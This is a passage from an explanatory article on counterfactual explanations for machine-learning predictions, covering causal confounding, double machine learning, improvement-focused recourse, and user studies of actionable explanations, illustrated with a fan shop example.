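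On German credit data, Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 50 people whom a model had rated as risky. The actions from plain counterfactuals required on average 39% more effort when the model was a logistic regression and 65% more when it was a decision tree. These figures depend on their causal model being right. They chose which variables affect which, then estimated the equations by fitting linear regressions to the same kind of observational data that a predictive model uses.

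They acknowledge that the true causal model is rarely known. Using a plain counterfactual as advice doesn't avoid the problem, because it assumes that no input responds to any other. A rough range for how strongly one input responds to another can be better than that assumption. If the competitor might match anything from none to all of the fan shop's price cut, the owner would need to take between $3.33 and $6.67 off the price, which is enough to show that relying on price alone is risky.

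### When the model mistakes a sign for a cause

An input can predict an outcome without affecting it. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues at Microsoft, shows this with a simulation of 10,000 subscribers to a product. The researchers wrote the simulation's equations, so they knew what caused subscribers to renew. They then trained an XGBoost model to predict renewals from eight inputs, including each subscriber's discount and the amount spent on advertising to them, and used SHAP to see what the model had learned.

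In the simulation, going from no discount to the maximum of 50% would raise a customer's chance of renewing from 50% to about 54%. But discounts appeared to reduce renewals, because the sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed to need the product less, and those customers were less likely to renew. The data contained no measure of need, so the model could not separate the effect of need from that of the discount. A variable such as need, which influences both an input and the outcome, is a *confounder*.

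Advertising appeared to increase renewals, although its true effect was zero. The company spent more on active users and on people whose renewal came soon after a product upgrade, and both groups were more likely to renew anyway. Here the data included the confounders, but the model still relied on advertising because XGBoost favours simple models and advertising spend summarised usage and upgrades in a single number.

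Dillon and colleagues did not run a counterfactual search. One that could change only discounts and advertising, both of which the company controls, would return smaller discounts and more advertising, because those changes raise the predicted chance of renewal. In the simulated world, the company would then have cut discounts that help a little and paid for advertising that does nothing.

Restricting the search could even make the mistake harder to notice. The model also linked bug reports to renewal, because people who use and need the product report more bugs. An unrestricted search might therefore recommend more bug reports, and a manager would see at once that something was wrong. The same manager might accept advice to advertise more, because it sounds sensible.

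Controllable inputs are especially exposed to confounding because someone chose their past values, often in response to expected demand. Shops discount what isn't selling and advertise before their busy season. The weather, by contrast, doesn't depend on demand for fans. In the simulation, the model estimated the effect of the regional economy well because the economy varied independently of everything else. A search restricted to controllable inputs may therefore be limited to those whose effects the model has learned worst. Uncontrollable inputs can mislead too. In Kinjo's data, searches for sake and hot pot may rise together simply because it is winter.

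*Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials* (2026) presents a neural network that estimates how demand for many products responds to their prices, but warns against reading the estimates as fully identified causal effects. The effect of one product's price on another's sales is especially hard to estimate, because it is often weak and shops tend to change several prices together.

### Double machine learning

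If the data include the confounders, an analyst can often remove their influence. Suppose the fan shop's owner has always advertised more when the forecast was hot. For each degree the forecast was above the seasonal average, customers bought three more fans and the owner spent about $500 more on advertising. Each $1,000 of advertising sells four fans, but weeks with $1,000 more advertising were also about two degrees hotter, and the heat sold another six. In a model that leaves out the forecast, $1,000 of advertising will appear to sell about ten fans. To sell 120, the model would recommend spending $2,000, which would bring sales to only 108.

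*Double machine learning* corrects this in three steps:

1. Predict advertising from the forecast and subtract the prediction. What remains is how much more or less the owner spent than usual for that forecast.
2. Predict sales from the forecast and subtract the prediction. Each degree brings five extra fans, three from the heat and two from the advertising that usually goes with it.
3. Compare what remains of sales with what remains of advertising. Weeks with $1,000 more advertising than usual for their forecast sold four more fans than usual, which is the true effect.

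In symbols, let $Y$ be the outcome, $D$ the input whose effect we want, and $X$ the confounders. If the effect of $D$ is a constant $\theta$, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)\big(Y_i - \hat\ell(X_i)\big)}{\sum_i \big(D_i - \hat m(X_i)\big)^2}$$

where $\hat m$ predicts $D$ from $X$, and $\hat\ell$ predicts $Y$ from $X$. Both can be any machine-learning model, which helps when the confounders act in complicated ways.

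*An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method needs two predictions. Flexible models always make some errors, but subtracting predictions from both the outcome and the input being changed limits the effect of small errors on the final estimate. The method also trains each prediction model on one part of the data and applies it to another, because a model applied to data it had memorised would leave misleading remainders.

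The method works only if some variation in advertising spending remains after the first step. If the owner had spent exactly $500 per degree every week, no calculation could separate the effect of advertising from that of the heat.

In the subscriber simulation, double machine learning fixed the mistake about advertising. After accounting for the other inputs, Dillon and colleagues found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (P = 0.85). But the estimate for discounts was still wrong. It remained strongly negative because the method could not adjust for customers' need for the product, which was not in the data.

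### Which variables to adjust for

Adjusting for every available variable can also give a wrong estimate. In the same simulation, sales calls lead to further contact with the customer, and both encourage renewal. Adjusting for the further contact removes part of the sales calls' effect from the estimate. A counterfactual search makes a similar error if it increases sales calls but holds the further contact fixed, as the loan search did with savings.

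Dillon and colleagues nevertheless consider it generally safer to adjust for a variable when in doubt, since failing to adjust can make effects appear that don't exist. *Goodness of fit is not the objective in causal-first projects* (Vincent, 2026) illustrates the danger of following that advice too readily. In its example, an online shop shows follow-up advertisements to people who have visited its website, and more of them to people who already intend to buy. In a simulation of 4,000 users, the advertisements increase purchases by 1.79 units on average, of which 0.8 is a direct effect and the rest comes from people spending more time on the site.

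Vincent fitted two models to these data. One adjusted only for earlier visits to the site, as a rough measure of the intention to buy. The other also included time on the site after the advertisement and an engagement score recorded after the purchase. The larger model fitted the data much better, but it made the advertisements seem to have little or no effect. Part of their benefit was counted as an effect of time on the site, and the engagement score distorted the comparison because both advertisements and purchases raise it. The smaller model's estimate was much closer to the true effect, but still inexact because earlier visits measure intention imperfectly.

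A shop that chose its model by predictive accuracy would pick the larger one and might cancel advertising that works. When it is unclear which variables to adjust for, those measured before the decision are usually safer than those the decision could have changed.

The choice of prediction method also matters. Ahrens and colleagues re-examined a study of how pay affects the time it takes to fill jobs on an online work platform. Machine-learning methods that seemed reasonable gave substantially different estimates, some of which would lead to different conclusions about the labour market. The researchers recommend comparing several methods and stress that none can replace careful thought about the assumptions.

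### Evidence from real shops

Researchers can't check an estimate from a shop's records against a known right answer, as they can in a simulation. Gupta and Surendran (2025), in *Causal inference and model explainability tools for retail*, used 2019 to 2024 data on product lines at Lowe's, the American home-improvement retailer where they work, to estimate how sales change when sellers are slow to answer customers. When they adjusted only for negative customer opinions, slow answers appeared to increase sales. When they also adjusted for underperforming products and items out of stock, the estimated effect became negative.

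Gupta and Surendran call the negative sign correct because they expected it, but they had no experiment to check it against. Slow sellers may also cause bad opinions, in which case adjusting for opinions hides part of the harm. Before the analysis, the researchers had cut 64 columns of data to seven, dropping variables that were noticeably correlated with others. This simplifies the model but could also discard confounders. Their result is good evidence that the estimated direction of an effect can depend on what an analyst adjusts for, but weaker evidence that they found the true effect.

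A larger analysis, *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026), covers 8,642 clothing and shoe products on Amazon between February 2023 and July 2025. It adjusts for differences between products using their descriptions and images as well as ordinary data, and it uses Amazon's sales ranks in place of sales figures. A 1% higher price was associated with a fall of about 1.1% in the rank-based measure, or roughly 1.8% fewer sales under the paper's conversion. The estimate barely changed across seven sets of product information and three methods.

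That stability is reassuring about the variables in the data, but it can't rule out a confounder that all seven sets leave out. The estimate still assumes that, after accounting for the product information, price changes are unrelated to unobserved changes in demand. A sudden fashion for a certain shoe could violate this assumption by raising both its price and its sales. The paper therefore includes a sensitivity analysis, which estimates how much missing information it would take to change the conclusion that sales fall by a larger percentage than prices rise. The fan shop's owner could similarly ask how strong an unrecorded influence would have to be before the advertising campaign stopped being worth its cost.

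### When the owner needs an experiment

If an important confounder is missing from the data, no adjustment can remove its influence unless something else in the data measures it. Dillon and colleagues conclude that reliable estimates then require some randomness in how the input was set. The fan shop's owner could toss a coin each week to decide whether to advertise. Hot weeks would then be as likely to have advertising as not, and the same would be true of weeks with any other influence on sales, even one nobody recorded. Over enough weeks, the difference in average sales between weeks with and without advertising would show how much advertising affects sales.

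Sometimes a company can't randomise the decision itself but can still learn from partial randomness:

- It can randomly encourage some customers to try a new feature, for instance by email, and use the difference in uptake to estimate the feature's effect.
- If it introduces a change in some regions before others, it can compare how sales develop in each.
- If only customers above a certain revenue qualify for an offer, it can compare those just above the limit with those just below it.

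Each method has its own assumptions. The regional comparison, for example, works only if the regions would otherwise have developed alike. *Causal Multi-Task Demand Learning* (2026) presents a method that learns from many selling contexts at once and relies on some prices having varied for reasons unrelated to local demand. On artificial data, it beat standard methods when confounding was strong, but one standard method could estimate baseline demand more accurately when confounding was weak.

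### Can a wrong model still give good advice?

A biased estimate doesn't always lead to a bad decision. Suppose a fan costs $20 at the regular price, and the owner wants to bring in as much money as possible. If each dollar off really sells six more fans, the best price is about $18.33, which brings in $2,017. A confounded model in which each dollar sells only four more fans would recommend $22.50, which brings in $1,913. The model's estimate is wrong by a third and it moves the price in the wrong direction, yet revenue is only 5% below the best possible, because revenue changes slowly near its peak. (Leaving the price at $20 would have brought in $2,000, so the owner would still have done better to ignore the advice.)

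Kallus and Bertsimas (2023), in *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational Data-Driven Optimization*, study this possibility for companies that set prices from past data but cannot identify causal effects. They derive limits on how much revenue such a company can lose by treating predicted demand as if price caused it. They also develop a statistical test for whether the resulting prices are measurably worse than the best ones, and apply it to data on how a lender set interest rates. They conclude that the predictive approach is often powerful in practice but has limitations.

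This is less reassuring for someone using a counterfactual explanation. Kallus and Bertsimas consider a company that wants the highest revenue and loses little if its decision is slightly off. A counterfactual search finds a change just large enough to reach a target, so any overestimate of the change's effect means missing the target. For example, the owner who spent $2,000 on advertising expected 120 sales and got 108.

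### A better prediction or a better outcome?

A higher prediction helps the fan shop only if customers buy the fans. But a loan applicant whose score rises gets the loan, because the lender acts on the prediction, even if the change that raised the score didn't make the applicant more likely to repay. The German applicant who could qualify partly by getting a telephone is probably an example.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes *acceptance*, a change in the model's decision, from *improvement*, a change in the real condition that the model tries to predict. In its example, a hospital uses a model to keep out visitors who probably have Covid. The model relies partly on symptoms, so a visitor with a cough could get in by taking cough drops but would be no less infectious. Vaccination, by contrast, reduces the risk of infection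 itself.

The interventions of Karimi and colleagues don't solve this problem. Their causal model covers how the inputs affect one another, but the search still aims only to change the prediction. König and colleagues add the real outcome to the causal model and look for the cheapest action that is likely enough to improve it:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P\big(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid x, do(a)\big) \ge \gamma$$

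$Y^{\text{post}}$ is the person's real outcome after the action (1 if good), and $\gamma$ is the required probability of success. Only actions that affect causes of the outcome can meet this requirement. If the lender's model predicts accurately after people have acted, improvement also leads to acceptance. When $\gamma$ is 95% and such a model accepts anyone whose predicted chance of a good outcome is above 50%, at least 90% of those who follow the advice will be accepted.

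König and colleagues tested this on four artificial or partly artificial datasets. In three of them, people could easily change a sign of the outcome instead of its cause. Both plain counterfactuals and the interventions of Karimi and colleagues then led to almost no improvement in the outcome. In a hiring example, these methods recommended only changes to the applicant's profile on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, such as more frequent contributions. The new method recommended a degree or more work experience. Its advice also kept working when the researchers replaced the model with another of similar accuracy, while the advice from the other methods usually did not.

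The better advice takes more effort to follow, since a degree takes years and a busier GitHub profile may take an afternoon. König and colleagues argue that an employer who guarantees to accept applicants who take the easy route commits itself to hiring unqualified people, and that one who doesn't guarantee it may waste the applicants' time. This argument is good when the model is reasonably fair and accurate, but much weaker when the model has wrongly refused someone who is already qualified and has nothing to improve. König and colleagues also accept that fooling a model may be justified if the model's purpose is morally questionable.

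### When many people follow the same advice

Advice that works for one applicant may stop working once many people follow it. If thousands of programmers use software to generate GitHub activity, that activity no longer indicates skill. The next version of the employer's model will give it less weight, and the people who followed the advice may be refused again. Methods such as ElliCE protect advice against changes in the model, but here people cause the change by following the advice.

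König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, consider a new model trained on data that include people who followed the old model's advice. They call the advice *performatively valid* if the best possible new model still accepts everyone the old model would accept after they follow it. Assuming no unobserved confounders, they prove that advice can fail this test only if it recommends changing an effect of the outcome (as GitHub activity is an effect of skill), or if the original decision or the advice depended on such an effect.

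The second problem can arise even when the recommended change is a real cause of success. In one of their examples, half the applicants have a degree, and an unmeasured trait, autonomy, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The employer therefore rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have autonomy of 0.55 or less.

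Suppose these people all get degrees. The degree helps, but only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, about 18% of the group, become qualified. Among earlier applicants with a degree, 55% were qualified. If a fifth of the data for the next model comes from people who followed the advice, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls to about 43%. A model that requires at least 50% will then reject everyone with a degree, including those who would have been accepted before.

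König and colleagues show that advice to change only causes stays valid under some common assumptions, such as when unmeasured influences simply add to the measured ones. They also compared the methods in simulations, including one based on data about students' first-year college grades. After retraining, the share of people accepted in the college setting fell by nearly 80% for both plain counterfactuals and the interventions of Karimi and colleagues. The share did not fall in any setting for improvement-focused advice.

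These simulations were a hard test for the methods that did badly. Each simulation had one input that caused the outcome and one that the outcome caused. The researchers made the second easier to change, so those methods always recommended changing it. The fall would be smaller where causes are easier to change or fewer people follow the advice. The results also depend on knowing which inputs are causes, and a lender with ordinary application data may not know that.

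### Still true of the model

One reply to all these objections is that a counterfactual explanation is a statement about the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues presented it that way, and such a statement requires no knowledge of what causes what. In the subscriber simulation, "With more advertising, the model would have predicted that this customer would renew" is true, even though more advertising would not have made the customer renew. The statement is also useful because it shows that the model relies on advertising as a stand-in for something else.

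Such explanations are also still useful for contesting a decision, as in the law-school experiment. König and colleagues would therefore show them alongside improvement-focused advice, which leaves out any input that doesn't cause the outcome, such as a country of origin that a model links to Covid risk. Karimi and colleagues still see a use for them in checking models for fairness and robustness, but would prefer to call them "contrastive", since "counterfactual" suggests a causal claim.

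The reply works less well for restricted counterfactuals, because they are restricted so that someone can act on them. An owner who reads that spending $2,000 on advertising would bring sales to 120 will naturally take this as a prediction about customers.

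## Do people find explanations limited to controllable inputs more useful?

Much of the work on restricted counterfactuals rests on the assumption that people will find them more useful. Langer and Valera (2024) treat this as a hypothesis in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*. They propose that anyone affected by an AI-based decision has a primary need for an explanation they can act on.

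An explanation limited to controllable inputs could be more useful in several ways. The fan shop's owner might *prefer* it to an unrestricted one. It might help the owner *understand* the model better, and so predict more accurately what the model would forecast for some other week. It might lead the owner to *choose* a better plan, or bring the shop a better *outcome*, such as more fans sold for the same money. An explanation can be better in one of these ways and worse in another. In one experiment from 2025, most people preferred the kind of explanation that sometimes gave them worse results.

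### What people change when they imagine an alternative

Psychologists studied a related question long before explainable AI. Girotto, Legrenzi and Rizzo (1991) found that when people read about someone failing to reach a goal and then imagine how things could have gone differently, they tend to change events that person controlled. Readers told that the fan shop had a bad week would be more likely to think "if only the owner had advertised" than "if only it had been hotter". Frosch, Hancock and Egan (2015) separated the cause of a bad outcome from an enabler, a condition that let the cause take effect, and varied which of them someone could control. When only one was controllable, people more often imagined changing that one.

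Whether an action seems appropriate matters, as well as whether the person controlled it. In two experiments, *Counterfactual thinking about controllable events* (McCloy and Byrne, 2000) found that people more readily imagine undoing a controllable action if it seems inappropriate. Someone who went into debt to pay for a parent's medical care controlled that decision, but may not accept that it should have been different.

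The alternatives people imagine also depend on whether they only read about an event or see or experience it. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (Girotto, 2011) describes four studies about a person who picks the harder of two tasks and fails. People who read the story thought about picking the easier task, while those who watched the attempt or made it themselves thought about other ways to solve the harder one. Most of the research below may therefore not reflect how real applicants think, because its participants read about imaginary loan applicants or pretend to be one.

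These experiments also concern alternatives that people think up themselves, not explanations they are given. If people already think first of what they control, an explanation limited to those inputs will suit them, but they may learn less from it.

### Do people prefer them?

Kirfel and Liefgreen (2021) reported that actionability affects how people judge counterfactual explanations of automated decisions. In *One counterfactual does not make an explanation*, Butz, Hommersom and colleagues (2022) tested whether people prefer actionable explanations by having them choose between two true explanations of the same outcome. For example, a person would not have heartburn if they had less stomach acid, or if they had eaten a banana instead of fried chicken. Stomach acid is the more direct cause, but people can't control it directly.

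The researchers analysed 49 people's answers to 13 such questions about heartburn, car accidents and loans. Afterwards, the participants ranked the inputs by how easy they would be to change. In 402 of the 637 choices (63%), people had picked the explanation they themselves considered more actionable. The share was 67% for heartburn, 64% for accidents and 57% for loans, the field's standard example. The result for loans could be due to chance.

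People probably do prefer more actionable explanations, but only moderately. About three-quarters of the participants chose the more actionable explanation more often than the less actionable one. Some may have ranked an input as easy to change because they had just chosen it, which would exaggerate the effect. The participants also disagreed with the researchers about which explanation was more actionable in 241 of the 637 cases, so an analyst who decides what other people can change should expect to be wrong fairly often.

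Two other studies come close to comparing restricted with unrestricted counterfactuals. In *Evaluating the Practicality of Counterfactual Explanations*, Spreitzer, Haned and van der Linden (2022) asked people to judge counterfactuals from CARE, the layered method whose creators had left a user study for later, and from the original search method of Wachter and colleagues. People found CARE's more practical, though the result varied between datasets. CARE does more than limit which inputs may change, however, so the result can't be attributed to those limits alone.

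The other study concerns GAM Coach, a tool that lets people set a permitted range for each input and say how hard it would be to change. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) reports that GAM Coach users preferred their personal plans to the default counterfactuals. Both studies asked for opinions, so they don't show whether the preferred advice would have worked better.

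### Do people want to be told what to do?

An explanation can also name an action. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* reports a study in which 54 online workers played loan officers. In each of 15 cases, they ranked three explanations for a customer. The plain counterfactual stated only the required change, such as an income above $42,000. Another explanation added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan, and the third added a general one, such as finding ways to reduce debt. The specific action came first in 49% of the rankings, the general one in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%.

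The preference weakened when the customer's income was too low. Many participants thought the suggestions to change jobs, find a second job or get a promotion were condescending. Most research on recourse treats income as controllable, but people may not want a lender to tell them how to raise it. The plain counterfactual also did relatively well in several cases where the lender had approved the loan and the customer had nothing to fix. These participants were choosing what to say to somebody else, and a refused applicant might be more easily offended or more eager for help.

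In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang found that preferences depend on the situation. Their program explains the behaviour of smart homes, where automatic rules control the devices. Suppose a lamp turns on when someone wants the room dark. The program looks for the smallest change that would have kept it off, and discards changes the person can't make, such as changing the weather. If a person can't set something directly, the program checks whether they could control the conditions that determine it. It then ranks the remaining options, partly by how few changes they need.

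Seventeen people compared counterfactuals limited to controllable inputs with causal explanations of why the device had acted as it did. They preferred the causal explanations when they were short of time, and liked their simpler language, but preferred the counterfactuals when they wanted to solve a problem. This pattern makes sense, but 17 people are too few to show how common it is. The comparison also doesn't test whether the limit itself makes counterfactuals more useful, because it didn't include any that change uncontrollable inputs such as the weather.

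### Rating how actionable an explanation is

Researchers often call their explanations actionable without asking anyone who might use them. Singh, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI*, offer a questionnaire instead. They call an explanation actionable if people can use it to identify actions that would change the decision. Its seven items ask whether the information:

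- is clear
- gives the reasons for the decision
- fits the person's circumstances
- is socially appropriate
- helps correct misunderstandings about the person
- points to at least one feasible action
- helps break an action into steps

To test the questionnaire, the researchers split 165 online workers into two groups. One group compared pairs of explanations and chose the more actionable one, without being given a definition of "actionable". This group ranked explanations that name an action highest, followed by counterfactuals and then typical examples from the data. The other group rated the same explanations with the questionnaire, and their ratings broadly agreed with that ranking.

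The results for the separate items are more informative than the overall ranking. People were clearly better able to break the task into steps when the explanation named an action. But plain counterfactuals helped them about as much to find a feasible action, perhaps because most people can think of a way to reduce a debt once they know the debt matters.

Half of the scenarios were about employees. A model predicted whether each employee would resign, and participants imagined being the employee's supervisor. These scenarios are closer to the fan shop than a loan is, because a manager uses the model to decide what to do. One employee, Tanya, worked overtime and was unhappy with her colleagues. A supervisor could cut her overtime but couldn't directly change how she felt about them. In these scenarios, the three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in how personally relevant or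 socially appropriate people found them. Singh and colleagues suggest that relevance mattered less because the advice concerned someone else's career.

The questionnaire measures only how actionable an explanation seems. A suggestion to "cut the price by $2.31 and spend $1,540 on advertising" would probably score well whether or not customers respond to either change.

### Do people understand the model better?

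In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested 252 people's understanding with questions that had right answers. Participants saw decisions on imaginary loan applications. Some saw counterfactuals with exact values, such as an income of $1,000, and others saw ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. The explanations were given as numbers, sentences or pictures.

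People who saw ranges answered more questions correctly, felt they understood more and were more confident. The format affected how long they took but not how well they understood. Confidence was also correlated with correct answers. This is reassuring because a person who is confidently wrong could waste months on the wrong change.

The four inputs were the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and its length. Applicants could at least try to change all of these, so we learn little from the experiment about whether leaving out uncontrollable inputs makes explanations more useful. It does suggest that a restricted counterfactual is better presented as ranges. The fan shop's owner could read that any price cut between $2.31 and $3, together with $1,540 to $2,000 of advertising, brings predicted sales to at least 120 if the week turns out as forecast. The owner could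 then choose a round price and an advertising package that the radio station sells.

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, tested whether it is better still to let people choose the restrictions themselves. In their study, 64 students spent half an hour working out how a model used its inputs, and could generate as many counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings. For a second group, the program randomly varied how readily the search changed each input, and sometimes excluded an input. The third group controlled these settings with sliders. An excluded input stayed at its factual value, like the weather in a restricted search for the fan shop.

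| Average result | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about the model (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Belief that they understood it (out of 7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

The differences in test scores and satisfaction were small enough to be due to chance. Students who controlled the settings were more frustrated than the other two groups, and less sure that they understood the model than students with fixed settings. They excluded inputs about a third of the time, which Kölmel and colleagues interpret as an attempt to simplify the task.

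This is good evidence that adding sliders doesn't automatically give people more insight, but weaker evidence against letting them rule out what they can't change. The inputs were meaningless variables called A to E, so students had no reason to exclude any as beyond their control. The fan shop's owner knows that the weather can't be changed and needs to say so only once. With about 21 students per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues in which counterfactuals that took account of users' feedback improved understanding, satisfaction and trust, but warn that in many comparisons of this kind, the interactive version also gave people more information.

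Limiting explanations to controllable inputs could slow learning. VanNostrand and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuhl and colleagues in which people learned an abstract game faster from the nearest counterfactuals than from more plausible ones. The experiment tested plausibility rather than controllability, but either requirement can rule out the nearest counterfactual, which may best show where the model changes its output.

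### When readers take "if" for "is"

People can also misunderstand what a counterfactual is. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) studied judges who saw counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score used in decisions about releasing defendants before trial. The judges almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for real ones. When an explanation described what the system would recommend if the defendant had another pending charge, they wanted to take the alleged crime into account. One judge went back to the original decision after realising that the defendant's record had not changed.

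A judge can't control anything in a defendant's history, so an explanation limited to what the reader controls would have been empty. Explanations that changed the history could still help a judge assess the system. One judge said they might trust the system less if a hypothetical change caused a large jump in the recommended supervision.

Better wording might prevent some of this confusion. *Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) classifies inputs by whether and how people can change them, and uses these classes in explanation templates. The phrases in the templates came from a user study.

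Readers may draw the wrong conclusion about the world even when they know the change is hypothetical. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, ask whether explanations of a model's predictions distort people's beliefs about causes. The question matters most for counterfactuals limited to controllable inputs, because they read as advice.

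### Do people choose better and get better results?

Upadhyay and colleagues measured what people did with an explanation by having participants play career counsellors for students who had failed to get an internship. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in each of four skills, and each extra course added a star. Participants could recommend up to four courses over the next three semesters. They earned a small bonus if the student's next application would succeed, and a larger one if the student could apply sooner.

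Every participant worked with two kinds of explanation. One was a counterfactual, which gave the nearest set of ratings that the model would have accepted. The other listed the three most important skills in order, much like the reasons that American lenders give. The courses needed to follow the counterfactual fitted into two semesters for some students but took three for others, even though a different combination would have worked in two. The program that produced the explanations had no information about the timetable.

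The first experiment included 100 people in its analysis:

| Result | Counterfactual | List of skills |
|---|---|---|
| Successful applications | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters when it did not | 2.90 | 2.47 |
| Participants who preferred this explanation | 74% | 26% |

The semester averages cover only successful applications, which all took two or three semesters. So when the timetable was awkward, about nine in ten successful plans made with a counterfactual took three semesters, compared with about half of those made with a list. Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even though the instructions stressed speed and the practice tasks used awkward timetables. With the list, people had to work out a plan themselves and more often thought about time.

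Two further experiments tested other explanations. Showing how much each skill mattered, as feature attribution does, did not significantly improve on the plain list. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more successful applications than the list did, but students still had to wait longer when the timetable was awkward. The plain list was the least popular explanation in every experiment.

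These results are evidence against treating preference as a measure of usefulness. Their bearing on restricted counterfactuals is less clear. A student could improve any of the four skills, so every input was controllable by the usual definition, but some of the recommended courses were not offered within two semesters. A search that took the timetable into account could have held fixed the skills those courses taught and found the faster plan. Upadhyay and colleagues reply that no algorithm can account for every circumstance that matters to a person. Barocas and colleagues had already raised the same objection about lenders. The fan shop's owner, though, could enter their own limits and search again.

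The researchers also designed the timetable to conflict with the advice, so the experiment shows that counterfactuals can lead people to worse plans, but not how often this happens. However, Upadhyay and colleagues report that in a study by Celar and Byrne, counterfactual explanations improved people's own decisions more than causal explanations did.

### A more direct test

None of these experiments followed real applicants through to a second decision, or managers who set actual prices or budgets. A survey by Keane and colleagues, cited by Upadhyay and colleagues, covered more than 100 methods of generating counterfactuals and found that only 21% had been tested with users.

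To compare the two kinds of explanation directly, researchers could give shop managers the original sales model from the fan shop example and a target of 120 fans. Half would receive the restricted counterfactual, and the other half would receive the unrestricted one, which relies partly on a warmer week. All the managers would then answer questions about the model and write a plan, and some could try their plans in their own shops.

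The most interesting result would be how the second group handles the weather. Managers who ignore it and make only the other two changes will miss the target in the model. Those who notice the gap and cut the price further will reach 120, so the restriction would have spared them only the work of calculating the extra cut. The second group might also do better on questions about hot weeks, because only its explanation mentions the temperature.
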